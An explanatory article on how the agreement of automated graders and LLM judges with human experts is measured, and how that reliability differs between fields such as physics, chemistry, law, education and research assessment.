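# How the reliability of automated graders varies between academic and professional fields, and when results from different fields should not be combined

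## Automated graders and how their agreement with experts is measured

An automated grader is a program that scores or gives a verdict on work in place of a human expert. School systems use these programs on student essays, AI developers use them on language models' answers, and researchers have tried them on journal articles. Most newer graders are LLM judges, which are large language models (the technology behind chatbots) that follow written grading instructions. Expert marking is slow and expensive, while a program can grade thousands of answers overnight.

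How well an automated grader agrees with experts depends on the field, meaning a subject area with its own experts and standards, such as chemistry, law or history. It also depends on the measure of agreement, because the same grader can score well on one and poorly on another.

### What a grader takes in and gives out

The oldest kind of automated grader is a statistical model trained on human-marked answers to predict the mark from the text. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) therefore treat the automated score as a prediction of a human rating in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, a study from the testing organisation ETS.

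The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes such a scorer in official use. The state's reading and writing tests produced about 9.7 million written responses that spring. A scoring engine marked all of them, and its score was final for about 72%. Human raters decided the final score for the rest, which included a random sample and responses where the engine's confidence score was low. Developers fitted separate models for each question, using human scores for that question, and held back 15% of the marked responses for testing. The engine uses features of writing quality, such as spelling and sentence variety, and features of meaning. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, traces the move from features that engineers chose by hand to neural networks that learn features from marked essays, and then to LLMs that need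 few marked examples or none. In the studies Uto reviews, models trained on marked essays still tend to perform better when many such essays are available.

An LLM judge can start grading without any marked examples. *RoPoLL* (2026) formally defines one as a combination of a language model, a rubric and a parser. The rubric is written text that specifies what to score, the score range and the output format. The parser is a small program that extracts the score from the model's text. Changing any part produces a different grader, so a reliability figure applies to the whole combination, not to the language model alone.

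LLM judges also differ in what they receive besides the work itself. Some get only general criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. In G-Eval, as *RubriX* (2026) describes it, the model expands the criteria into evaluation steps before filling in a score. Others get a reference answer. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used a judge of this type, with two prompts that present the reference and the candidate answer in opposite orders to offset any preference for whichever text comes first. Each prompt returns 0, 2 or 4 for no, partial or exact alignment, and the final score is the average of the two ratings divided by 4.

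Rubric judges commonly use one of two designs. In the first, the rubric describes each score level, typically 1 to 5, and the judge returns the level that fits best, along with written feedback. In the second, the rubric breaks quality into many yes-or-no criteria. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses the second design for physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Its judge sees the response and a single criterion, but not the original task, and answers yes or no. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of law grading, describes two other methods. A program can measure how closely the wording of an answer resembles a reference text, or it can compare two answers and pick the better one, which produces a ranking but no grade.

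### Pass or fail: one example, several measures

Checking a grader requires expert labels, which are the scores or verdicts that qualified humans give the same work. Suppose experts label 100 answers and find 60 correct. The grader passes 54 of those 60 and 8 of the other 40.

| | Experts: correct | Experts: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 54 | 8 | 62 |
| Grader fails | 6 | 32 | 38 |
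| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Suppose experts judge 60 of 100 answers good and 40 bad, and an automated grader passes 54 of the good answers and fails 32 of the bad ones. Percentage agreement is the share of answers on which the grader and the experts agree, here (54 + 32)/100, or 86%. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the grader passes, 54/60 = 0.90. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, 32/40 = 0.80. Neither sensitivity nor specificity is very informative alone, since a grader that passed everything would have a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the two, which gives 0.85 in this example.

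That same pass-everything program would agree with the experts on 60 answers out of 100, which sounds like partial success. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would give:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. In the example, the grader passes 62% of the answers and the experts pass 60%, so $p_e$ is 0.62 × 0.60 + 0.38 × 0.40 = 0.524. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524), or about 0.71. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0, which the pass-everything program gets, means agreement no better than chance.

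The correction for chance agreement can be large. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 LLM judges on JudgeBench, a test in which the judge picks the objectively correct answer from a pair. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched the labels on 66.7% of items, but its kappa was only 0.309 because random guessing would match about half.

Macro-F1 is the usual measure for yes-or-no criteria. F1 is calculated for each verdict and combines precision (for "pass", the share of the grader's passes that were deserved) with recall (the share of deserving answers that it passed). The formula is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the correct uses of that verdict, FP the wrong uses and FN the misses. F1 is 108/122 = 0.89 for "pass" and 64/78 = 0.82 for "fail", and macro-F1 is their average, 0.85. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large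 language models* (2026) adopted macro-F1 because AI answers missed more criteria than they met, and averaging over verdicts keeps the more common verdict from dominating. Collot and colleagues object that macro-F1, like kappa, still changes with the share of good work in the sample, whereas sensitivity and specificity do not. This matters most when comparing fields, because that share is rarely equal between them.

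### Scores on a scale

Many graders return a number, and then it matters how far off a wrong score is. Quadratic weighted kappa, the standard measure in essay scoring, charges each disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of work to which the grader gives score $i$ and the expert gives score $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if their scores were unrelated, and $N$ is the number of score levels. On a scale from 0 to 10, the penalty is 1/100 for giving a 7 to an essay the expert scored 8, and 36/100 for giving it a 2. Exact agreement would count both as equal errors, so *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) prefers the weighted form for its graded scale. Squaring the difference is a convention, and *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026)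 points out that the fixed penalty may not match what the levels of a rubric mean, and that the measure also depends on how the scores are distributed.

The ordinary, or Pearson, correlation measures how closely the grader's and expert's scores follow a straight line. Rank correlation measures how well they agree on the order of the essays, ignoring the size of the scores. Spearman's version is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks. Kendall's version is the share of essay pairs that the grader and expert put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, leaving ties aside. Both versions run from −1 to 1.

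Adding the same amount to every score leaves all these correlations unchanged. Nagl notes that a correlation of 1 is possible even when every grade is three points too high, an error that doesn't affect a ranking but can change who passes. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that consistently scores 0.3 below the human raters on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with them is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45.

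### How well the experts agree

A grader's kappa is better judged against the human agreement level, meaning how often experts in the field agree with each other, than against fixed cut-offs. A widely used convention from 1977 labels anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but its inventors offered no evidence for the cut-offs. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which checks AI responses for violations of a rubric, an LLM judge matched human raters 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Pairs of humans matched 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76, so the judge agreed with humans nearly as well as humans agreed with each other.

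In other studies, the agreement between experts that serves as the benchmark is much lower or higher. Two physicians who applied the same medical criteria for *JHealthBench-L* (2026) agreed on 75.6% of items, a kappa of 0.512. The specialists behind ProfBench reached 0.912 on a sample of 1,127 verdicts, using a version of kappa for more than two raters. A grader at 0.71 would look strong compared with the physicians but weak compared with the ProfBench specialists.

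Measured agreement also depends on how the expert label is constructed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that the same judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

Averaging several experts' scores gives a grader an easier target to match than one expert's scores, because the experts' individual errors partly cancel. In one of Uto's simulations, with scores from 0 to 10 and fairly noisy raters, two raters reached a weighted kappa of 0.68 with each other. A grader with as much error as one rater would reach 0.75 against the mean of the two, and a grader with no error would reach 0.89. A grader can therefore exceed human agreement without being better than a human, and human agreement is not the upper limit that many studies assume. Nagl finds this mismatched comparison in studies of legal grading, which often compare the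 automated grader with a majority or mean score but compare the humans with each other.

### Three ways a grader can differ between fields

A grader may rank work less accurately in one field than in another. For example, if it scores weaker history essays above stronger ones, perhaps because it rewards a fluent style that historians discount, its rank correlation with the experts drops in history.

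An automated grader may also be more lenient or harsher than the experts. Leniency is the grader's average score minus the experts' average on the same work. Testing programmes usually divide this difference by the standard deviation of the scores and call the result the standardized mean difference. Texas flags a question when it passes 0.15 in either direction. Leniency depends on the grader as well as the subject. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), an LLM was the most lenient scorer on both tasks, and a model trained on human marks was the strictest.

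The grader's scores may instead be noisier, varying at random so that the same essay gets a 6 on Monday and an 8 on Tuesday. Noise also changes how individual essays rank, so a single correlation can't distinguish it from a consistent misjudgment of quality. Repeated grading helps to separate the two, because averaging over many runs reduces random error but not a consistent bias, such as an undue preference for fluent prose. However, a grader can be consistent without being accurate. In the study by Norman and colleagues, a small open model called Qwen 3 8B reproduced its own verdicts almost perfectly (0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Yet the answer shown first won at a rate 19 percentage points away from the even split that swapping the order should produce.

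These faults can hide behind the same figure. Uto uses a close approximation that splits weighted kappa into a correlation $r$ and a penalty for differing averages $\mu$ and spreads $\sigma$ of the grader's scores ($g$) and the experts' ($e$):

$$\kappa_w \approx r \cdot \frac{2\sigma_g\sigma_e}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_e^2+(\mu_g-\mu_e)^2}$$

A grader can have the same weighted kappa in two fields while making different kinds of errors. If its chemistry scores have the same mean and spread as the experts' scores but a correlation of 0.80 with them, its weighted kappa in chemistry is about 0.80. If it scores every history essay exactly 0.71 standard deviations higher than the experts do, its weighted kappa in history is also about 0.80. Subtracting a constant would make the history scores match the experts' exactly but would not improve the chemistry scores.

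Even perfect ordering in every field is not enough for a comparison between fields. Here are six invented essays, marked from 0 to 10:

| Essay | Expert score | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry A | 4 | 6 |
| Chemistry B | 6 | 8 |
| Chemistry C | 8 | 10 |
| History A | 5 | 3 |
| History B | 7 | 5 |
| History C | 9 | 7 |

Within each field the rank correlation is 1. Weighted kappa is 0.57 in both, because the formula squares the difference in averages and so loses its sign. On these figures the grader looks equally good in chemistry and in history. But it is two points too lenient in one and two points too harsh in the other. The experts' averages are 6 for chemistry and 7 for history; the grader's are 8 and 5. Of the nine possible pairings of a chemistry essay with a history essay, the grader gets five the wrong way round, slightly worse than tossing a coin. (All this assumes that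 a 7 from a chemist and a 7 from a historian mean the same thing, which itself needs an argument.)

So the grader's scores can rank essays within chemistry or within history, but they cannot show which field's essays are better. In practice, scores are often used across fields. A benchmark may average an AI system's results over ten fields, or a university may compare a chemist's papers with a historian's. Errors that differ by field then affect the pooled result, the single figure computed over all the work. Which comparisons do scores from several fields support?

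## What checks by field have found for AI answers and student work

An automated grader can match experts closely in one field and poorly in another. In a 2025 test by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with physicists at a macro-F1 of 90 out of 100 but with chemists at only 68. In another 2025 test, the same model did worst in physics and much better in chemistry. The gaps between fields are large but depend on the grading task, so a reliability figure for physics from one kind of grading can be misleading for another.

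### Professional reports in four fields

The figures of 90 and 68 come from ProfBench, whose judges answer yes or no to one criterion at a time. It contains 80 tasks, 20 each in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Experts with a doctorate (for the sciences), an MBA (for the business fields) or equivalent experience wrote the tasks in 2025. They chose work that they might give a junior colleague and that needs an answer several pages long. One chemistry task requires eight linked calculations about neutralising a mixture of two acids. One finance task is to write an investment memo on how a vaccine fund raised money from bond investors.

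The expert who set each task also wrote its criteria, about 30 per task on average. One chemistry criterion, for example, requires a pH of 9.05, give or take 0.05. The same expert then marked three AI answers, from OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1-0528, against every criterion, for a total of 7,347 verdicts. Two more experts from the same field re-marked some of these, and the kappa of 0.912 mentioned earlier comes from that re-marking.

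Wang and colleagues then ran dozens of language models as judges on half the data, about ten tasks per field. The table gives macro-F1 (0 to 100) for a small open model from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B) and three larger models from 2025. Reasoning effort is how much reasoning text a model generates before it answers.

| Judge | Physics | Chemistry | Finance | Consulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 76.2 | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 |
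| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80.9 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 86.8 | 68.6 | 71.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 90.2 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 87.3 | 70.2 | 71.9 | 82.6 |

Chemistry scores vary little between judges. Most judges scored between 67 and 70, and none scored above 70.2. Llama 3.1 8B scored a point higher than GPT-5 in chemistry, but 14 points lower in physics. Finance has a similar ceiling, at 73.4. A very weak judge can still score much lower, as GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, did in chemistry with minimal reasoning (55.3). Among judges that are at least moderately competent, greater ability seems to improve scores only in physics and consulting.

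Reasoning usually improves judges' scores in physics. GPT-5's physics score rose with each increase in reasoning effort from minimal to high, while its chemistry score stayed between 67.9 and 69.3. GPT-5 nano gained 18 points in physics. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, was one exception, falling from 85.0 to 75.7 in physics when it reasoned first. Physics is also not the easiest field for every judge. It was the hardest for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which scored 60.4 in physics and 69.4 in chemistry.

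GPT-5 at high effort scored 21 points lower in finance than in physics, and the share of criteria that the AI answers met can't explain that gap. Macro-F1 changes with this share, which could affect comparisons between some fields, but the share was almost the same in physics (40.3%) and finance (39.1%). It was higher in chemistry (59.4%) and consulting (56.5%).

Disagreement among the chemists is also an unlikely explanation. The kappa of 0.912 covers all four fields, so the chemists' own figure could be lower. But with about half of all criteria met, that kappa means two experts differed on only about 4% of verdicts. Even if chemistry supplied a quarter of the sample and all of those disagreements arose there, two chemists would still have agreed about 82% of the time, whereas a macro-F1 of 68 corresponds to agreement of around 70%.

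The wording of the criteria is a more serious worry. One chemistry criterion requires the answer to describe "the mechanism of the ylide formation" as a substitution reaction. (An ylide is a reactive compound that chemists use to build carbon double bonds.) In the AI answer, a substitution first makes a salt, and a base then removes a proton from the salt to give the ylide. The judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, marked the criterion as unmet because the step that forms the ylide is not a substitution. Wang and colleagues count this as the judge's mistake, but textbook chemistry supports the judge's reasoning.

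If a handful of criteria are as loose as this one, every careful judge will lose the same marks, and the similar chemistry scores across judges will partly reflect faults in the rubric. Because every judge marked the same ten or so chemistry tasks, the repeated 68s are good evidence about those tasks but weaker evidence about chemistry in general.

Wrong verdicts on single criteria also changed the total scores surprisingly little. Wang and colleagues finally chose a version of gpt-oss-120b as the judge, with its reasoning effort set by field, and its overall scores for the three AI systems came within 1.3 points of the experts' scores. Mistaken passes and mistaken fails must largely have cancelled out. The published results give the judge's leniency toward each AI system, which was small, but not its leniency in each field, so a user can't tell whether the errors in chemistry made the answers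 look better or worse than they were.

### Checking an answer against a reference

Many graders have the simpler task of deciding whether a response matches a correct answer they are given. AI developers use such programs, called verifiers, to train models on problems with known solutions. Verifiers can still make mistakes, because the same answer can be written as "NaCl" or "sodium chloride", and a formula can be correct in many forms.

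*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, at the level of university courses and academic competitions. (Yan and colleagues have a different benchmark with the same name, which covers general, logical and mathematical reasoning.) QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, wrote one long response to each question. Two annotators labelled each response as right or wrong, and a third person reviewed the label. Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.88 to 0.92.

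Some verifiers were small models trained for this one task, such as the xVerify series, and others were general models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and its successor Qwen3. Each verifier received either the whole response or only the final answer, and could write either a few words or several pages before its verdict. The next table gives accuracy, the percentage of verdicts that matched the experts', for verifiers that received the whole response and could write several pages.

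| Verifier | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-9B-C (trained) | 83 | 94 | 96 | 90 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B (trained) | 76 | 89 | 81 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | 78 | 87 | 89 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (general) | 78 | 92 | 90 | 62 |
| Qwen3-14B (general) | 85 | 97 | 93 | 84 |

The trained verifiers do worst in mathematics and the Qwen2.5 models in biology. In mathematics, the xVerify models mostly err by rejecting correct answers. The version with 8 billion parameters accepted only 56% of correct answers in mathematics, compared with more than 90% in each of the other three fields. Its 82% accuracy in mathematics does not show how often it rejects correct answers. If used to train a model, it would mark nearly half of the model's correct mathematical answers wrong.

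Accuracy also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, which differs sharply between fields. Li and colleagues give the mix only for the whole benchmark, but each field's mix can be worked out from their percentages. The physics figures fit a set of 997 responses, of which 876 had the same label. A program that always gave that label would be 88% accurate in physics, slightly better than Qwen2.5-7B. Always giving the most common label would be 64% accurate in mathematics and 55% in biology, where it would match Qwen2.5-7B.

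Correcting for chance agreement makes the comparison fairer. Calculated from these counts, Qwen3-14B's kappa is about 0.86 in physics, 0.84 in chemistry, 0.69 in biology and 0.68 in mathematics. Qwen3-14B is therefore still more reliable in physics than in mathematics, but raw accuracy is a poor guide to the size of the difference.

The biology results need particular caution, for reasons the overall scores don't reveal. The paper describes about 1,000 questions per subject, but its overall scores only make sense if biology supplied about 250 of the tested responses. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has an overall accuracy of 82%, while the plain average of its four fields is 77%. Its biology accuracy was also unstable, at 69% when it could write only a few words and 55% when it could write at length.

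Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, made a deliberately harder test of the same kind. SCI-VerifyBench has 500 items in each of the same four subjects and another 500 general science questions. Within each group, 350 items are real AI responses. The other 150 are correct answers rewritten in an equivalent form, such as a rearranged formula. To find difficult cases, the researchers gave candidate items to five language models and kept those on which the models disagreed. Human experts then supplied the labels, and only items on which all the experts agreed went into the test. Here is the accuracy of four judges in percent:

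| Judge | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.6 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 89.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.8 | 67.8 | 84.2 | 86.0 |
| xVerify-8B | 72.8 | 55.6 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 87.6 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 94.4 |

All 18 judges that Zheng and colleagues tested scored lowest in physics, even the best of them in that field, SCI-Verifier-8B, which they had trained on other items from the same collection. The items were chosen to be hard, so these percentages are not fair estimates of how the judges would do on ordinary answers. The selection may also have been harsher in some fields than in others, which would distort the comparison between fields.

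### The same judge, a different weak field

Three of these judges appear in two of the tests, and their results in physics and chemistry are worth setting side by side.

| Judge | Test | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | ProfBench (macro-F1) | 90.2 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5 | SCI-VerifyBench (accuracy) | 74.6 | 88.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning | ProfBench (macro-F1) | 89.5 | 68.9 |
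| gpt-oss-120b | SCI-VerifyBench (accuracy) | 67.8 | 84.2 |
| xVerify-8B | VerifyBench (accuracy) | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| xVerify-8B | SCI-VerifyBench (accuracy) | 55.6 | 80.8 |

Macro-F1 and accuracy are different measures, so scores in different rows are not strictly comparable, but the order of the fields within each row can be compared. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b judge physics better than chemistry when they check a report against an expert's criteria, but chemistry better when they compare a difficult answer with a reference. The xVerify model keeps the same order in both tests, but its physics accuracy drops by 37 points.

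A statement like "LLM judges are unreliable in chemistry" is therefore too broad to be useful, because a judge's reliability depends on the field, the type of task and how the items were chosen. A laboratory that wants a judge for chemistry reports should use ProfBench's 68 rather than SCI-VerifyBench's 88. If it only needs to match numerical answers to a key, perhaps neither figure applies, since ordinary answers are easier to match than the ones in SCI-VerifyBench.

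Whether better judges narrow the gaps between fields also depends on the task. In ProfBench, the gap between physics and chemistry grew from 7 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 12 for GPT-4.1 and 22 for GPT-5 at high effort, because only the physics score improved. In SCI-VerifyBench, the gap shrank from 20 points for Qwen3-4B to 13 for GPT-5. In VerifyBench, the gap between the best and worst fields also shrank, from 29 points for Qwen2.5-14B to 13 for Qwen3-14B, mainly because of the biology scores.

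All these judges date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The evidence above does not justify assuming that the newer judges are reliable in the fields where these were weak, or rejecting a current judge for chemistry because GPT-5 scored 68. If the ProfBench ceiling comes from loosely worded criteria, a better understanding of chemistry will not help future judges exceed it, and the remedy is to rewrite the criteria.

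### Health advice, law and finance

Clinical advice leaves more room for judgment than most questions in the tests so far, which have answers that experts can agree on. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. For each field they wrote 25 requests for advice, on matters such as food allergies or anxiety. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, answered each request. The experts and GPT-4 then chose the better answer in each pair.

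| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4 did better than chance but fell short of the experts' level in both fields. The four-point difference between the fields means very little, because with 25 requests in each, it amounts to a single request. The order also reversed when Szymanski and colleagues asked which answer was more accurate. On that question, GPT-4 in its expert role agreed with the psychologists 80% of the time and with the dietitians 67%.

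The role instruction raised overall agreement by one request in each field, but agreement with the psychologists about which answer was clearer fell from 70% to 40%. Narrower questions such as clarity each came up only about ten times per field, so that 30-point drop amounts to about three answers. The study is an early result on models that newer ones have replaced. It is a reason to check a judge against clinicians before using it for health advice, but it can't establish that dietetics is easier to judge than mental health.

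*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of 600 finance and 500 law questions, with criteria written by professionals. To choose a judge, the team had two experts and several LLMs mark answers to 101 of the questions. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at an average kappa of 0.605, OpenAI's o4-mini at 0.603 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.535. The two experts agreed with each other at 0.589, so by this standard GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were as good as a second professional.

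These results pool finance and law, with one kappa for both. They would look the same if the judge were well above the experts' level in finance and well below it in law. A law firm considering o4-mini would need the figure for law alone.

How a judge compares with human experts also depends on how much the experts agree with each other. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 80.2 in PRBench and 71.0 on the finance tasks in ProfBench. Agreement between experts varied far more, with a kappa of 0.589 in PRBench and 0.912 in ProfBench. GPT-4.1 therefore looks as good as a professional in PRBench and clearly worse than one in ProfBench. This may be partly because many PRBench questions ask for legal or financial judgment, on which two competent people can differ. In such a field, a judge can reach the human level without being especially accurate.

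### Student work

Schools have used automated scoring, and have had results by subject, for much longer than AI developers have used LLM judges. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* summarises a meta-analysis of 110 results from science education, which predate LLM judges and came from scoring models trained on human-marked answers. The average kappa with human raters was 0.64. Subject and type of algorithm were the two strongest influences on agreement, which was higher in biology than in physics or chemistry.

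Individual kappas ranged from 0.09 to 0.97, and most of the variation was between tasks within the same publication. Two questions from one physics course could therefore differ more in kappa than a typical physics question and a typical biology question. Biology's advantage may be partly due to the many studies that scored students' explanations of evolution, a well-studied task for which researchers had built dedicated tools. Applying the ranking to LLM judges would be a mistake, because the Qwen2.5 models did worst in biology.

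Scorers trained on marked answers also have trouble with subjects missing from their training data. SemEval, a series of public competitions in language technology, included this problem in its 2013 contest on student answers, where one test used science topics absent from the training data. An LLM judge can grade a new subject without any marked answers, so the question now is how well it does so.

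Researchers still use the science answers from that contest, known as SciEntsBank. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) used GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen models to score 996 of these answers three times each. The study examines, among other things, whether the scores beat simple measures of text similarity and whether they stay the same from one run to the next, although stable scores can still be wrong.

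*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) concludes from the literature that LLM scoring cannot yet replace human markers and is weakest for higher-order skills. It discusses a study by Emirtekin and Özarslan that compared four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, with human raters on university students' short answers. The models agreed moderately with the humans and much more closely with each other. If a teacher gets the same mark for an essay from three models, that agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the mark is right, because the models may share a tendency that human markers don't have.

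The evidence is also uneven across subjects. Emirtekin (2025) reviewed 49 studies of LLM-based assessment from 2018 to 2024 and found that they concentrated on reading comprehension, language education and computer science. Teachers of chemistry or history have far fewer relevant studies to consult, and the high agreement that some of the reviewed studies report may not hold in their subjects.

A school would benefit from knowing which questions a program is likely to mark well before relying on it. In *A comprehensive item pretesting study to develop an automated short-answer grading platform*, Kılıç, Cüvitoğlu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this for 73 short-answer questions on the history of the Turkish revolution, Turkish as a first language and science literacy. They first gave the questions to a small sample of students to see how difficult each one was and how well it separated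 strong students from weak ones. They also interviewed students about their thinking and asked four experts to rate how easily a machine could score each question. An LLM-based grader then marked the answers, and the researchers compared its weighted kappa on each question with what the pretests had suggested.

In history and Turkish, the statistics from the student sample correlated strongly with how well the grader later did, but in science literacy none of the pretest measures was a significant predictor. Kılıç and colleagues suspect this is because science answers vary more in wording and need more complex reasoning. They call their results preliminary, and they tested only 73 questions across the three subjects. An earlier rating scale for machine scoring, by Lottridge and colleagues, also worked better in some subjects than others. For now, a history department might use a pretest to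 set aside questions a program is likely to mark badly, but a science department would have to let the program mark a sample of answers to each question and compare the marks with a teacher's.

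## Scoring journal articles across 34 research fields

Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, and his colleagues have tested LLM judges on journal articles from every broad academic field. Most of their studies use the same rating scale and similar instructions, so fields are easier to compare than in the tests of AI answers and student work. In nearly every field, ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to articles from departments that experts rated more highly. It is less clear whether ChatGPT can pick out the better articles, because the experts' scores for individual articles no longer exist.

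### The Research Excellence Framework

The articles come from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research. For its 2021 round, 157 institutions submitted what they considered their best work from 2014 to 2020, in 34 broad fields. Two experts in the field scored each article for originality, significance and rigour. One star means nationally recognised work, two stars internationally recognised, three internationally excellent and four world-leading. The scoring took a year and decided where about £14 billion of public research funding would go, so the experts had good reason to score carefully.

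The REF then destroyed the article scores so that nobody could find out how an individual had done. It published only the share of each department's work that earned each number of stars. Thelwall and colleagues, who had temporary access to the article scores, calculated each department's average for journal articles before the deletion. They use that average as the score for every article from the department. If 90% of a department's articles earned four stars and 10% earned three, every article counts as 3.9, whatever its own score was.

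This substitution limits the correlation that even a perfect grader could reach. Suppose a strong department has 50 four-star and 50 three-star articles, an average of 3.5, and a weaker one has 50 three-star and 50 two-star articles, an average of 2.5. A grader that matched the experts on all 200 articles would have a correlation of 0.71 with the departmental averages, because the averages ignore the differences within each department. If the averages were 3.1 and 2.9, with the same spread of scores inside each department, the maximum would fall to about 0.2. A grader that is equally accurate in two fields can therefore have a higher correlation in the field where departments' averages are further apart.

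*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) explains that the method can still work because, if there is no bias, a grader that correlates better with the departmental averages also correlates better with the unknown article scores.

Bias can break that link. Suppose a grader gave four stars to every article from the strong department in the example and three to every article from the weaker one, perhaps because it favours the strong department's speciality. Its correlation with the averages would be 1, higher than the perfect grader's, even though it could not tell apart any two articles from the same department.

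### Two hundred articles from each field

*In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2024) sampled 100 articles from the highest-scoring department or departments in each field and 100 from the lowest-scoring, except in three small fields that had fewer than 200 articles. The two groups' average scores differed by 0.99 stars in a typical field, but the gap ranged from 0.27 to 1.67. Sampling the extremes makes a department's average score a better guide to the quality of its articles, and it also produces higher correlations than sampling from all departments would.

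The grader was ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that newer ones have since replaced. Thelwall and Yaghi gave it each article's title and abstract, with instructions adapted from the REF's guidelines for assessors. They had it score every article 30 times and averaged the scores to reduce random error.

The rank correlation between these scores and the departmental averages ranged from −0.12 in clinical medicine, the only negative value, to 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience. The lowest positive correlation was 0.08, in philosophy. Correlations were moderate or strong in the other health and life sciences, generally weaker in the physical sciences and engineering, where mathematics had the lowest, and weakest overall in the arts and humanities. Many of the margins of error overlap, so the differences between these broad groups are more certain than the order of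 individual fields.

Averaging ChatGPT's scores over more runs usually raised their correlation with departmental standing, but lowered it in some arts and humanities fields. More runs therefore don't help in those fields, because ChatGPT's average score for an article was only weakly related to its department's standing.

To judge these figures, Thelwall and Yaghi estimated the highest correlation a perfect grader could reach in each field. They drew scores at random from each department's published results, correlated them with the departmental averages, and repeated this 1,000 times. In many fields, especially in health and science, ChatGPT's correlation was very close to the maximum. In three fields it was slightly higher, though within the margin of error.

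Taken at face value, this would mean that a small language model could rank articles from their abstracts alone almost exactly as the experts did. Thelwall and Yaghi find that implausible and suggest instead that strong departments may write more ambitious abstracts, or that ChatGPT may somehow connect articles with the departments that produced them.

ChatGPT was also more lenient in some fields than in others. It gave higher scores than the experts throughout the health and natural sciences, and in a few other fields such as geography, archaeology, history and theology. It gave lower scores mainly in architecture and sport, and similar scores elsewhere. The missing article scores matter less here, because departmental averages are enough to estimate a sample's average. A university that used the raw scores to compare a chemist with an architect would give the chemist an advantage that the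 REF's experts did not. Thelwall and Yaghi suspect that ChatGPT favours the definite findings of quantitative research.

### Psychology and clinical medicine

The correlation of 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience is weaker evidence of ChatGPT's accuracy than it looks. This field had the widest gap between its top and bottom departments, which raises the correlation that any grader can reach. The departments also submitted work on different subjects. Articles from the top department, at Imperial College London, were mostly neuroscience, such as a study of nerve regeneration in rodents with spinal cord injuries. The lower-scoring institutions submitted social science, including a study of psychotherapists who worked remotely during the pandemic. ChatGPT often gave the Imperial articles more than three stars and usually gave the others three.

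These results could mean that ChatGPT gave higher scores to better research, or that it scores laboratory work above interviews regardless of quality. One article's score hints that ChatGPT rates certain kinds of research more highly. Imperial's lowest-scoring article reported an international trial of music therapy for children with autism, which found no benefit. Thelwall and Yaghi consider the trial clearly significant because it showed that a widely used therapy was ineffective.

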